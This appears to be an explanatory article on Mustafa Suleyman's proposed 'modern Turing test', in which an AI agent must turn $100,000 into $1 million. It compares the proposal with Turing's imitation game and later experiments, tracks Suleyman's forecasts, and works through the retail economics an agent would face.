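# The proposal to test AI by turning $100,000 into $1 million

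## What did Mustafa Suleyman propose, and why?

In 2023, the British AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "modern Turing test" that judges artificial intelligence by whether it can make money. An AI system gets $100,000 to build an online business and passes if it makes $1 million within a few months, with people doing little more than approving decisions and signing documents. The name refers to the test that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through text conversations.

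Suleyman dropped out of Oxford, worked as a negotiator for the United Nations and the Dutch government, and founded the AI laboratory DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010 (Daniel, 2024, *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool*). Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014. By the time he proposed the test, Suleyman had worked in AI for more than a decade and was running a newer company, Inflection AI. He is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, where his job includes building the company's own models.

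### Language models and agents in 2023

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of human writing to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard ran on such models. On its own, a language model only produces text, so it can draft an email to a factory but cannot send it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, email and a bank card, so it can take many steps towards a goal by itself.

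An AI agent usually works in a loop. The model receives the goal and writes a next action, such as a web search for suppliers. Ordinary software carries out the search and returns the results to the model as new text, and the model then writes the next action. The loop runs until the model treats the goal as met or somebody stops it. An early mistake can carry over into every later step, so a long task is much harder for an agent than any single step would suggest.

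Suleyman proposed his test in July 2023 in an MIT Technology Review essay, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. The strongest public model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, which he described there as very good at outlining a strategy and drafting some copy. Two pieces of software suggested that more was possible. AutoGPT ran a loop of the kind just described, stringing together tasks that a language model carried out one at a time. LangChain was a toolkit for building applications on top of language models. People were already trying to make money with AI on a small scale. In HustleGPT, an experiment from that year, a user gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and followed its instructions for turning a profit. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) compared HustleGPT with Suleyman's test, where the budget is a thousand times larger and the AI has to do the work itself.

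Suleyman acknowledged that existing AI systems fell short of what the test required. Agents needed reliable memory, up-to-date data on things like components and shipping, and better hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones that all serve it. Interfaces that would let a program operate a bank account or place an order with a manufacturer were still under development. He also expected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to help, and wrote that developers were working hard to combine it with language models.

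### The instruction

Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 to invest and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". He expects this to involve researching and designing products, dealing with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiating contracts, and creating and running the marketing. People would give approval at various points, open the bank account and sign documents, and the AI would do the rest.

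The account and the signature need a human because banks and suppliers have to deal with a legal person. Suleyman sets no limit on how often a human may give approval, and someone who approves every purchase can also steer the business.

The essay draws on *The Coming Wave*, a book Suleyman wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, published in September 2023. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong quotes the book's version of the test in *Book review*. That version has the same stake, target and few months, but the AI has to make its million on Amazon, while the essay allows any retail site.

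Many people will have heard of the idea from news reports that appeared before the book, some of which changed it slightly. In Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), published in June, the AI devises an original product, draws up an e-commerce plan, finds manufacturers and lists the item for sale, which is close to the essay. In The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, the AI generates a $1 million profit, which is harder than taking $1 million from customers. Suleyman's word, "make", could mean either.

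Suleyman wants to know whether an AI can make a meaningful difference in the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such", so passing his test would not settle whether the AI is intelligent. In a larger distortion, Business Insider (2023) told its readers that the test measures human-like intelligence, and Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots* repeated the claim.

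### Why he wanted a new test

Suleyman argued that the Turing test could no longer serve as a goal because language models were on the verge of passing it in 2023 and arguably already had. He also told Bloomberg, in remarks that Fortune reprinted, that we learn nothing from a pass about what a system can do or understand, or about whether it can plan over long and abstract stretches of time, which he regards as key to human intelligence. In the essay, he adds that even as AI was beating the test, nobody was any clearer about what AI could achieve or how it would affect society.

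For this reason, Suleyman focuses on the actions a system can take, which he considers separate from the text it can generate. A language model might write a flawless business plan and never sell anything. He expects people outside the laboratory to notice what a system does.

This explains why he wanted a test of action, but not why the action should be making money. He explained that most plainly two and a half years later on Moonshots (2025), a podcast that the American entrepreneur Peter Diamandis hosts with colleagues. He said AI had moved from recognising things to generating them, and he expected a system that generates well at every step to produce useful actions over a sequence of steps. Such a system would resemble a project manager or a startup founder. He argued that such a worker should be measured in the workplace rather than with academic benchmarks, and that economic performance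 is measured in dollars. This is a fair argument for economic tests in general, but it does not show why the test should involve retail or a tenfold gain. A test could equally well measure how many dollars an AI earns by doing ordinary bookkeeping for clients.

Another of his reasons concerned the public debate. In 2023, he thought, nearly everyone was talking either about the AI already on their phones or about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the glossary on *The Coming Wave*'s website describes as AI that outdoes the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. He expected something in between to arrive sooner than AGI and already change a great deal. He named it artificial capable intelligence (ACI), which the book, as reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence*, defines as "the point at which AI can achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight".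 At this stage, AI has passed the modern Turing test but has not run away into superintelligence, so passing the test is meant to mark the stage's beginning.

How well the test indicates ACI depends on the definition of ACI. The glossary's definition requires "a wide range of complex tasks", but an AI could pass the test by building one successful shop without showing that it can do a wide range of other things. Suleyman assumes that an AI that can run a shop can do those things too, which may be reasonable, since running a shop takes many different skills. He coined the term ACI to get people to look at something other than AGI, but according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper lists it among the existing frameworks for defining AGI.

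### What a pass would mean, and why he wanted a pause first

Suleyman expects a pass to be "a seismic moment for the world economy". He argues that a vast range of business tasks require only a computer, and that most of the world's economic output runs in some way through screens that an AI could use. An AI able to run one business from a screen could therefore go into an existing company, learn its history and needs, and sell, hire, plan and lobby on its behalf, while a small team of managers checks its work. AI would then be a worker itself, rather than an aid to productive workers, and he thinks people would really start to feel the loss of jobs. In January 2024, as Daniel reported, he was still warning that AI is in the long term a tool for replacing labour.

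The weakest part of Suleyman's argument is the step from one web shop to the whole economy. Output can pass through screens even when the work behind it is physical, and somebody still has to make, store and deliver whatever the AI sells. An established company also has staff, customers and obligations that a new shop does not. Suleyman asserts the generalisation without arguing for it at length, though his essay is short and written for a general audience.

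The same generality worries him, because an AI that can pursue a sales target with little supervision could pursue other targets for other owners. His examples range from arranging birthday parties and answering email to winning elections, taking enemy territory and hacking a rival's core systems. He expects that nearly everyone will eventually have access to such systems, as happened with smartphones, with effects he calls chaotic and unpredictable. He therefore thinks there should be a conversation, and likely a pause, before anyone launches a system like this.

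Finding out whether an AI passes the modern Turing test requires letting it deal with real suppliers and customers, which is what Suleyman wanted people to hold off from doing. He doesn't resolve this conflict in the essay. He writes that capable models are coming "for better or worse" and that this is why a simple test is needed, which suggests that he saw the test partly as a way to warn the public that a new phase had begun. He doesn't say who would impose the pause, how long it would last or under what conditions it would end.

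The book does not fill the gap, judging by the LessWrong review. Its central theme is containment, the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar count autonomy among the four features of the new technologies that make containment harder. But the reviewer complains in *Book review* that Suleyman gives only one sentence to advising developers to avoid autonomy and self-improving AI, and says little about which rules anyone could enforce. The reviewer also quotes him as finding "compelling evidence that containment is not possible", which is hard to reconcile with a call for a pause unless that call is read as a hope.

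By the end of 2025 the mood around the test had changed, and speakers on Moonshots talked about meeting again to drink champagne once an AI had passed. Suleyman was still concerned about control, however. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) summarises a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times in which he argued that nobody should bring a superintelligence into the world without being sure of controlling it. He also said that China can withdraw an AI deployment quickly, if arbitrarily, and that the West has no comparable mechanism. This worry is more specific than the one in the essay because it also covers what happens after a launch, whereas a pause comes before one.

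### How the wording changed

Suleyman's essay called for the AI to make the $1 million on a retail platform in a few months. Later versions have looser conditions, and people other than Suleyman introduced some of those changes.

Diamandis and his co-hosts recorded Moonshots' *Mustafa Suleyman* (2025) on 5 December 2025. One of them asked why Microsoft was not leading the way with economic benchmarks for its own agents. Suleyman did not name any. He explained where his idea had come from and reduced it to the question of which model would be the first to make a million dollars from $100,000. He mentioned neither retail nor a deadline. An interviewer then supplied the phrase "10x return on investment by an agent", and Suleyman answered "Exactly". *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, the newsletter post in which Diamandis retold the conversation, includes the interviewer's phrase in a quotation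 from Suleyman. The change is small, but "return on investment" is a fund manager's language and suggests trading far more readily than finding a factory.

A month later he posted the test on the social network X. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* gives the wording: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" He called this the next big milestone on the way to AGI. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported the post on 6 January 2026. The word "legally" is new and rules out theft and fraud, which the essay had not mentioned. But the question no longer mentions the shop, the deadline or the human approvals, so on a literal reading a lucky bet on a share price would now count.

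The shorter versions of the test look like abbreviations, and Suleyman probably did not mean them to drop the requirement to build a business. In the Financial Times interview five weeks later, as summarized by Stellar Moments, he again asked whether an AI can take $100,000, invent a product, build a business and market it until it has a million dollars. But a short version is easier to repeat than an essay, and anyone who treats the January wording as the rule will accept results that the July 2023 wording excludes.

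### His forecasts against the calendar

Suleyman has predicted when AI will pass the test, or something close to it, at least six times. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he was asked how long AI would need to pass an exam like the Turing test. He replied that it would be able to create and run its own business within five years, according to the news report in *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*.

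| When | What he forecast | Reported by | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI passes within two years | Fortune | June 2025 |
| July 2023 | Something like this "could be as little as two years away" | Suleyman | July 2025 at the earliest |
| September 2023 (the book) | Done with a few minor human interventions within a year | *Book review* | September 2024 |
| September 2023 (the book) | Probably done fully autonomously within three to five years | *Book review* | September 2026 to September 2028 |
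| January 2024 | AI can create and run a business within five years | *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions* | January 2029 |
| December 2025 | Agents become very good in "the next couple of years" | Moonshots | About the end of 2027 |
| February 2026 | Models pass this year | Stellar Moments | December 2026 |

The dates for the book are counted from its publication. On the podcast, Suleyman guessed that he wrote the passage in 2022, and counting from then would make both dates about a year earlier.

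The essay's forecast is the most quoted, but it is the hardest to hold Suleyman to because "as little as" sets only an earliest date. The firmer version, in which AI passes within two years, comes from press reports such as one in Fortune a few weeks before the essay. His book is more exact, and separates passing with a few minor human interventions from passing fully autonomously. The essay's test includes approvals and signatures, so it is plainly the first kind, which the book expected in about a year. More than two years after the book came out, Suleyman said on Moonshots that agents "don't really work yet", which is hard to reconcile with the one-year forecast. The forecast of full autonomy is still open.

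The year 2027, now often attached to the test, comes from an interviewer's interpretation of Suleyman's remarks. Suleyman had said that capable agents would come into view in the next couple of years. Later in the episode, the interviewer said he took this to mean 2027 and asked to be corrected if he had misunderstood. Suleyman went on to another subject without addressing the date. Diamandis's newsletter post presents 2027 as Suleyman's own prediction.

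The February 2026 forecast is shorter than the one he had made ten weeks earlier, and he seems to have been thinking of agents that were already in use. In the same interview he gave a timetable for office work. According to the headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, all white-collar work will be automated within 18 months. Stellar Moments reports a milder version, that AI will be able to do most of a regular professional's daily tasks in 12 to 18 months. Either way, he expected an AI to pass the modern Turing test first, which at least fits his idea that ACI comes before AGI.

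Suleyman has a commercial interest in saying that AI agents are nearly ready, because Microsoft sells AI products. On the podcast, he imagined that in five years the company might principally be selling agents that come with a certificate of reliability and safety. His admission that agents did not work yet went against that interest, so it deserves more weight. At the start of December 2026, his latest deadline was about a month away. The first businesses on the public list of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial in which AIs compete to make the most profit in the real world, were all losing money at that time.

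## How does it differ from a conversational Turing test?

Turing deliberately kept practical tasks out of his test, so it has less in common with Suleyman's than the shared name suggests.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. In the version that researchers usually run today, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

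Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, and typed answers hide the voice and the body. He thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. Players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", whereas Suleyman's test consists entirely of a practical demonstration.

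Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has only memorized it. He expected most people to accept that a machine thinks if it could defend the choice of words in its own sonnet, because otherwise they would have to doubt that anyone but themselves thinks. He claimed nothing about machines that fail. One objection, which he called very strong, was that a machine might do badly at the game because it thinks very differently from a person. He answered that nobody need worry about this if some machine does play well.

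Turing set no pass mark, but he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) note in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that later writers often treat this forecast as the threshold. The stricter standard is 50%, at which the interrogator does no better than chance.

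To do well in a conversational Turing test, a machine has to hide some of its abilities. Turing expected it to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. In his sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. According to DeepLearning.AI's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, programs in the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test competition that ran from 1991 to 2019, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than they needed to show intelligence.

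### A machine passes

The best evidence that language models can pass the three-player game comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human competing against the machine. The interrogator held two chats on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was with the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of only eight messages each.

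The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether the interrogators were paying attention. Every language model received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with some background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B also received a persona prompt, an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

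The researchers later ran 396 more games with 205 new participants, each game fixed at 15 minutes, to see whether more time would help interrogators identify the machines. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Persona prompt | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
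| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people in both groups. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

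Suleyman's 2023 claim that language models had arguably passed the Turing test was premature, at least for the three-player game. Jones and Bergen cite experiments with older language models in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### What the persona shows

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%, turning a clear failure into a clear pass. It changed how the model came across without improving its mathematics or reasoning. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a far less capable system.

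The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the player's writing style to explain their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human. That idea can change as people get used to chatbots, so a machine that passes one year might fail the next.

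The researchers reject the idea that the models won through superficial tricks alone. In each game the machine competes with a real person, so it has to seem more human than that person, which slang alone should not achieve. That seems right, but it defends the models' skill at imitation, which is narrower than the intelligence Turing had in mind. Bergen makes a more telling point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear humanlike but are perhaps less able to work out how to do so. People worked that out for them and wrote it into the prompt, whereas working out what to do is most of the task in Suleyman's test.

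### The two tests compared

| | Turing test | Modern Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An interrogator who knows that one player is a machine | Customers, through what they buy |
| What is scored | How often the interrogator takes the machine for the human | Whether $100,000 becomes $1 million |
| Is a human the yardstick? | Yes, in every game | No, the target is a fixed sum |
| Duration | Usually five minutes | A few months |
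| Cost | A few dollars a game | $100,000 at risk in each attempt |
| Repeatability | Hundreds of games per model | One result per attempt, in a market that keeps changing |
| Deception | The task itself | A violation, at least where it is illegal |

Customers in Suleyman's test do not know that they are judging anything. Someone buying a lamp online cares about the lamp and its price, and has no reason to wonder whether a person chose the supplier. The result is therefore not affected by an interrogator's expectations, though customers have prejudices of their own.

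An attempt at the modern Turing test can cost far more than a conversational game, which makes it harder to repeat. Rahimov and colleagues paid each participant at most a dollar, so a game with two participants cost at most two dollars in pay. The $100,000 an agent could lose in one attempt would cover the pay for at least 50,000 such games. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 with its persona in 254 games, enough for good and bad luck to average out. Few organisations would pay for even ten attempts at the modern Turing test, and by the second attempt competitors might have copied the product from the first.

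The Turing test rewards deception. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models it is "a game about lying", and a model that admits it is an AI loses at once. Suleyman's January 2026 wording rules out fraud, such as a shop lying to customers about what it sells, but it leaves room for lesser deception. An agent could negotiate with a factory by email under a human name, and its ability to pass as human would then help it in Suleyman's test too.

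An AI can pass either test and fail the other. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in experiments that Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025, but in December of that year Suleyman still said that AI agents did not really work yet. The five-minute chats did not test whether the model could keep track of an order for six weeks. Conversely, an agent might run a profitable shop, but if it answered every email within seconds, never got a sum wrong and knew the import duty on any product, an interrogator would identify it as an AI almost immediately. In Jones and Bergen's games, one of the more reliable grounds for a correct verdict was that a player did not know something an AI would know.

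### The case for a better Turing test

Rahimov and colleagues think researchers are giving up on the Turing test too soon. They want longer conversations, experienced interrogators, and payments for correct answers. To show that the setting matters, they gave the same language model an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, a participant chatted with the model for two minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. In the harder test, the participant had five minutes and two chats, one with the model and one with a person who was trying to help, and both people earned a bonus for a correct answer. When the model had instructions to act human, participants identified it correctly 44% of the time in the easy test and 71% in the harder one. Without those instructions, the figures were 68% and 93%.

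This is weak support for their case. Each of the four conditions had only 29 to 41 results, and the harder test differed from the easy one in several ways, so nobody can tell which change helped. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1/400 as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the Llama that Jones and Bergen tested, so a test that exposes it may not expose a much larger model.

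They also criticise Jones and Bergen's first experiments for short chats, for having participants switch between roles, and for offering no bonus. They argue that a machine cannot be more human than a human, so a score above 50% is a sign of a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen reply, persuasively, that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can beat most of them. Their 15-minute games partly answer the complaint about length. But Jones and Bergen agree that expert interrogators, or ones with money at stake, might do better, and they have not tested either.

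The more ambitious part of the proposal brings the Turing test much closer to Suleyman's. Rahimov and colleagues suggest that the players could place online orders, build websites and make presentations, with an expert such as a software engineer as the human player. This would drop Turing's ban on practical demonstrations and keep the human comparison that Suleyman's test lacks. It would also keep the flaw that the persona result exposed. If the interrogator still has to pick out the machine, an AI that builds a better website in a tenth of the time would be easy to identify, and would have to perform worse to pass. Comparing the quality of the two websites instead would solve this, but the test would no longer be a Turing test.

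### Earlier tests of action

The idea of judging AI by its work predates Suleyman's proposal. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" (quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. His examples, taken from an American list of job classifications, include paralegal, tour guide, dishwasher and roofer's helper. He expected colleagues to complain that this was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reports that he also wanted one general system that could learn any of these jobs, rather than a separate program for each.

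The coffee test is named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in a 2007 interview that we would never see a robot make a cup of coffee (quoted in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?*, 2007). Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test with rules. A robot arrives at the door of an unfamiliar home, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen and the equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues thought most ten-year-olds could do this with a little experience, and they treated it as a special case of Nilsson's test.

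A later proposal combines Turing's idea with Nilsson's. In 2025 Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" on Lenny's Podcast. An employer hires a worker for a month or more without knowing whether it is a person or a machine. If the employer wants to keep the worker and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed the test for that job.

All three tests give the machine a defined job. Nilsson's paralegal has an employer and a job description, the robot has to make coffee, and Mann's worker fills an existing role. Suleyman's agent is given only a sum of money to reach. It has to decide what to sell and to whom, and it loses real money if it chooses badly. This open-ended goal is the main new element in his proposal, and it tests judgement that an employee may never need. However, Nilsson's test covers far more kinds of work and can show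 partial progress. The modern Turing test is pass or fail, so an agent that turned $100,000 into $900,000 would get the same result as one that lost everything.

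## What would the AI have to do, and what would count as a pass?

An agent would have to make hundreds of decisions to carry out Suleyman's one-sentence instruction. It might, for example, choose to sell a folding clothes-drying rack for small flats.

### From idea to reorder

The agent begins without a product. To decide whether to sell drying racks, for example, it has to read listings and reviews, estimate how many people buy racks and at what price, and look for a fault that the existing ones share. Buyers might keep complaining that racks tip over when one side is heavier. The agent then has to judge whether enough people care about this to support a business, and it may not discover a mistake until it has spent most of the money.

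It can then either put its own brand on a rack from a factory's catalogue or design a new one. Andrew Youderian, who founded eCommerceFuel, a community of online shop owners, surveyed 300 stores for a 2026 report. According to *What 300 7-Figure Sellers Told Us About The State Of Ecom*, a My Wife Quit Her Job podcast episode about the survey, the share of stores that rebrand existing goods fell from 18% to 11% in three years, while the share that have their own designs made rose by almost half. A competitor can copy a rebranded product in a week, whereas an original one might take a year to develop. In Suleyman's essay, the AI researches and designs products, which suggests the slower route, but it would have only a few months. It would probably make a modest change to an existing rack, such as wider feet.

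The agent can specify the rack's materials, its dimensions and the weight it must bear, but it can't test a sample itself by hanging wet towels on it. It has to send samples to a testing laboratory or pay somebody to try them at home, then decide from their photographs and measurements whether the rack is good enough.

Next, the agent asks factories for quotes. The cheapest factory may insist on a very large first order or want most of the money before shipping. The agent has to negotiate the price, the quantity and the payment dates. It also has to settle who pays if 300 racks arrive bent, because one bad shipment could end the business if the contract doesn't cover it.

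The agent also has to book freight, work out the import duty, and hire a warehouse to store the racks and ship them to customers. It could avoid the warehouse by dropshipping, where the supplier sends each item straight to the buyer. This would tie up far less money, but dropshipping has become harder in the United States. My Wife Quit Her Job attributes this to the end in May 2025 of an exemption that let low-value parcels in duty-free. Of the surveyed stores, 4% now dropship, down from 9% three years earlier.

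To list the rack for sale, the agent needs photographs, a description and a price, and it must choose where to sell. The book's version of the test requires Amazon, which may make it harder than the essay's version. In Future Commerce's *The Blueprint for Independent Brands with eComFuel*, another podcast about the survey, Youderian says that stores selling mainly on Amazon grow more slowly and have worse margins than those selling mainly on their own websites. But Amazon already has plenty of regular visitors, which a new shop lacks.

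Whichever site it uses, the agent will almost certainly have to advertise, as 97% of the surveyed stores pay for traffic. It writes the adverts, decides how much to bid for each click, and drops the adverts that bring visitors who don't buy. Once orders come in, it answers questions and pays refunds. If many of the returned racks have the same broken hinge, it has to notice and use a different hinge in the next batch. A marketplace may also suspend the listing or hold back the shop's money, which can take up a week of a staff member's time in support chats, according to My Wife Quit Her Job.

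The factory needs weeks to make more racks, so the agent has to reorder before it knows how well the first batch will sell. It could order too few and run out just as its advertising starts to work, or order too many and have its money tied up in unsold racks.

Some of these steps, such as opening the bank account and signing the contracts, need a person. US law also requires online marketplaces to collect and verify large sellers' bank, tax and contact details. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the details for a company include either identification for a person acting on its behalf or an official document with its name and address.

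Amazon also has rules for the agent itself, which it announced in *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*. PPC Land reports that they cover any automated software or AI agent that accesses Amazon's services. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, agents may use the platform if they identify themselves as automated, comply with the policy and stop when Amazon asks. An agent could therefore attempt the book's version of the test openly, but Amazon could end the attempt at any time.

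### What the agent earns on one rack

Suppose the rack sells for $48. My Wife Quit Her Job recommends calculating profit by subtracting every cost that comes with a sale and then a share of the fixed costs. The figures below are invented, but they follow that method.

| For each rack | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price | $48 |
| Factory, freight and import duty | $19 |
| Delivery, packing and card fees | $9 |
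| Advertising | $10 |
| Refunds, storage and software | $2 |
| Profit | $8 |

The $19 product cost is about 40% of the price, so an agent that subtracted only that cost would think it was keeping 60% when it was really keeping about 17%. Product costs take a similar share, 39%, at the surveyed stores whose owners consider paid advertising their main strength, and 55% at the other surveyed stores.

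The advertising figure is the easiest one to get wrong. It depends on the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy something. If the agent pays 20 cents per visitor and 2% of visitors buy a rack, it spends $10 on advertising for each sale. If only 1% buy, it spends $20 and the shop loses $2 on every rack. The agent can't know the conversion rate before it opens the shop, and by then it has already paid for the racks.

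### How fast the money can grow

Each rack costs the agent $40 in total and brings in $48, so the money it spends grows by 20%. The $100,000 stake pays for 2,500 racks, which bring in $120,000. A selling cycle is the time from spending money on stock and advertising to having the proceeds back and ready to spend again. If the agent reinvests everything and earns the same fraction *r* in every cycle, then after *n* cycles it has

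$100,000 × (1 + *r*)^*n*

To reach $1 million, (1 + *r*)^*n* has to equal 10. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of cycles:

*n* = ln 10 / ln(1 + *r*)

At 20% a cycle, *n* is 2.303 divided by 0.182, or about 12.6. If each cycle lasts six weeks, the agent needs about 76 weeks, or nearly a year and a half. At 50% a cycle, it needs about 5.7 cycles, or 34 weeks. To finish in 26 weeks, a generous reading of "a few months", it would have to make about 70% a cycle. With the same costs, that would mean charging $68 for the rack instead of $48 without losing customers. Youderian told Future Commerce that raising prices has helped him more, and more quickly, than anything else he has done in business, but he wasn't referring to a 42% increase on a drying rack from an unknown brand.

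Real shops earn much less than 70% a cycle. That return corresponds to a net margin of 41%, while the average in Youderian's survey was roughly 10.5% to 11%, the lowest in the ten years since he began the surveys. Net margin is profit as a share of revenue, whereas *r* is profit as a share of the money spent, so a margin *m* corresponds to *r* = *m* / (1 − *m*). If the average store paid all its costs out of the stake, it would earn about 12% a cycle and take about 122 weeks to grow tenfold. Owners who gave their own financial knowledge the top rating had an average margin of 14.3%, but at that rate tenfold growth would still take about 90 weeks.

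An AI might have lower costs than these stores. Overhead, which includes salaries, rent and software, takes about 21.5% of revenue at the stores that don't specialise in paid advertising. If an agent had the average margin and no overhead, it would keep about 32% of its revenue and earn about 48% a cycle, enough to reach $1 million in about 35 weeks. That is a best case, because an AI would still have to pay for storage, software and computing. But it suggests that an AI's best chance of beating ordinary shops is to run a business with almost no staff.

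Six weeks, on the other hand, is probably too short for a product that a factory has to make and ship. The fastest-growing stores in the survey turned over their stock five or six times a year, or about once every two months. The average item stays in the warehouse even longer than that, because My Wife Quit Her Job calculates turnover by dividing a year's revenue by the value of the stock, and sellers usually value stock at what they paid for it. With two-month cycles, an agent with half a year would need to more than double its money in each one. The agent could grow its money faster if the factory let it pay after delivery, or if customers paid in advance, since it could then order more racks than its own money would buy.

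The formula also assumes that the return stays the same as the business grows. At 20% a cycle, the agent would be ordering about 22,000 racks at a time by the thirteenth cycle, nearly nine times its first order. The agent would have sold to the keenest buyers first, so each further customer would probably cost more to reach. Established sellers often struggle to maintain their margins as they grow. In *The Marketplace Pulse Seller Index Results (2026)*, Donovan (2026) reports that only 23% of 181 marketplace sellers were increasing both their revenue and their margins. Another 31% had rising revenue but flat or falling margins. The formula requires only that margins not fall, so between 23% and 54% of these sellers were growing as it assumes, and most of them were presumably growing far more slowly than tenfold in half a year.

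### Revenue or profit?

So far, "make $1 million" has meant that the agent ends up with $1 million. If it means taking in $1 million in sales, the test is much easier. At 20% a cycle, the shop sells $120,000 of goods in the first cycle, $144,000 in the second and about $173,000 in the third. Total sales pass $1 million in the sixth cycle, when the agent has only about $300,000. The table compares the two readings, again with six-week cycles.

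| Return per cycle | Net margin | Total revenue passes $1 million | Money the agent has then | Agent has $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11% | 42 weeks | $221,000 | 122 weeks |
| 20% | 17% | 36 weeks | $299,000 | 76 weeks |
| 50% | 33% | 24 weeks | $506,000 | 34 weeks |
| 70% | 41% | 24 weeks | $835,000 | 26 weeks |

If the $1 million means revenue, a shop with average margins could pass within ten months, and a shop that loses money could pass eventually. An agent that lost 5% of its money in every cycle would take in a total of $1 million from customers by the fifteenth cycle, but it would have lost more than half of its original $100,000. Revenue alone is a poor measure of success because it counts the same money again each time the agent spends it and earns it back.

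A third reading, which The Decoder adopted, requires $1 million in profit, so the agent has to finish with $1.1 million, including its original stake. At 20% a cycle, this adds only about three weeks to the 76.

The evidence favours reading the test as requiring the agent to end up with $1 million, not just to bring in $1 million of revenue. Fortune described the test in 2023 as turning $100,000 in seed money into $1 million, and Agarwal reported that Suleyman asked in a January 2026 post whether an agent can "turn it into $1 million". An agent that sold $1 million of goods that cost $990,000 would make only $10,000, so it would not have turned $100,000 into $1 million. The essay's wording is looser, though, and a company eager to announce a pass could cite it to justify counting revenue.

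Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as the agent's money. Near the end of an attempt, much of it will be in racks still at sea or in the warehouse. Counting them at the retail price would let an agent pass by placing a large order just before the deadline. Counting only cash would penalise it for preparing for the next cycle. The agent could also sell the whole shop, since a buyer might pay a lot for a fast-growing business. Suleyman doesn't say whether the proceeds would count.

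### What else the wording leaves open

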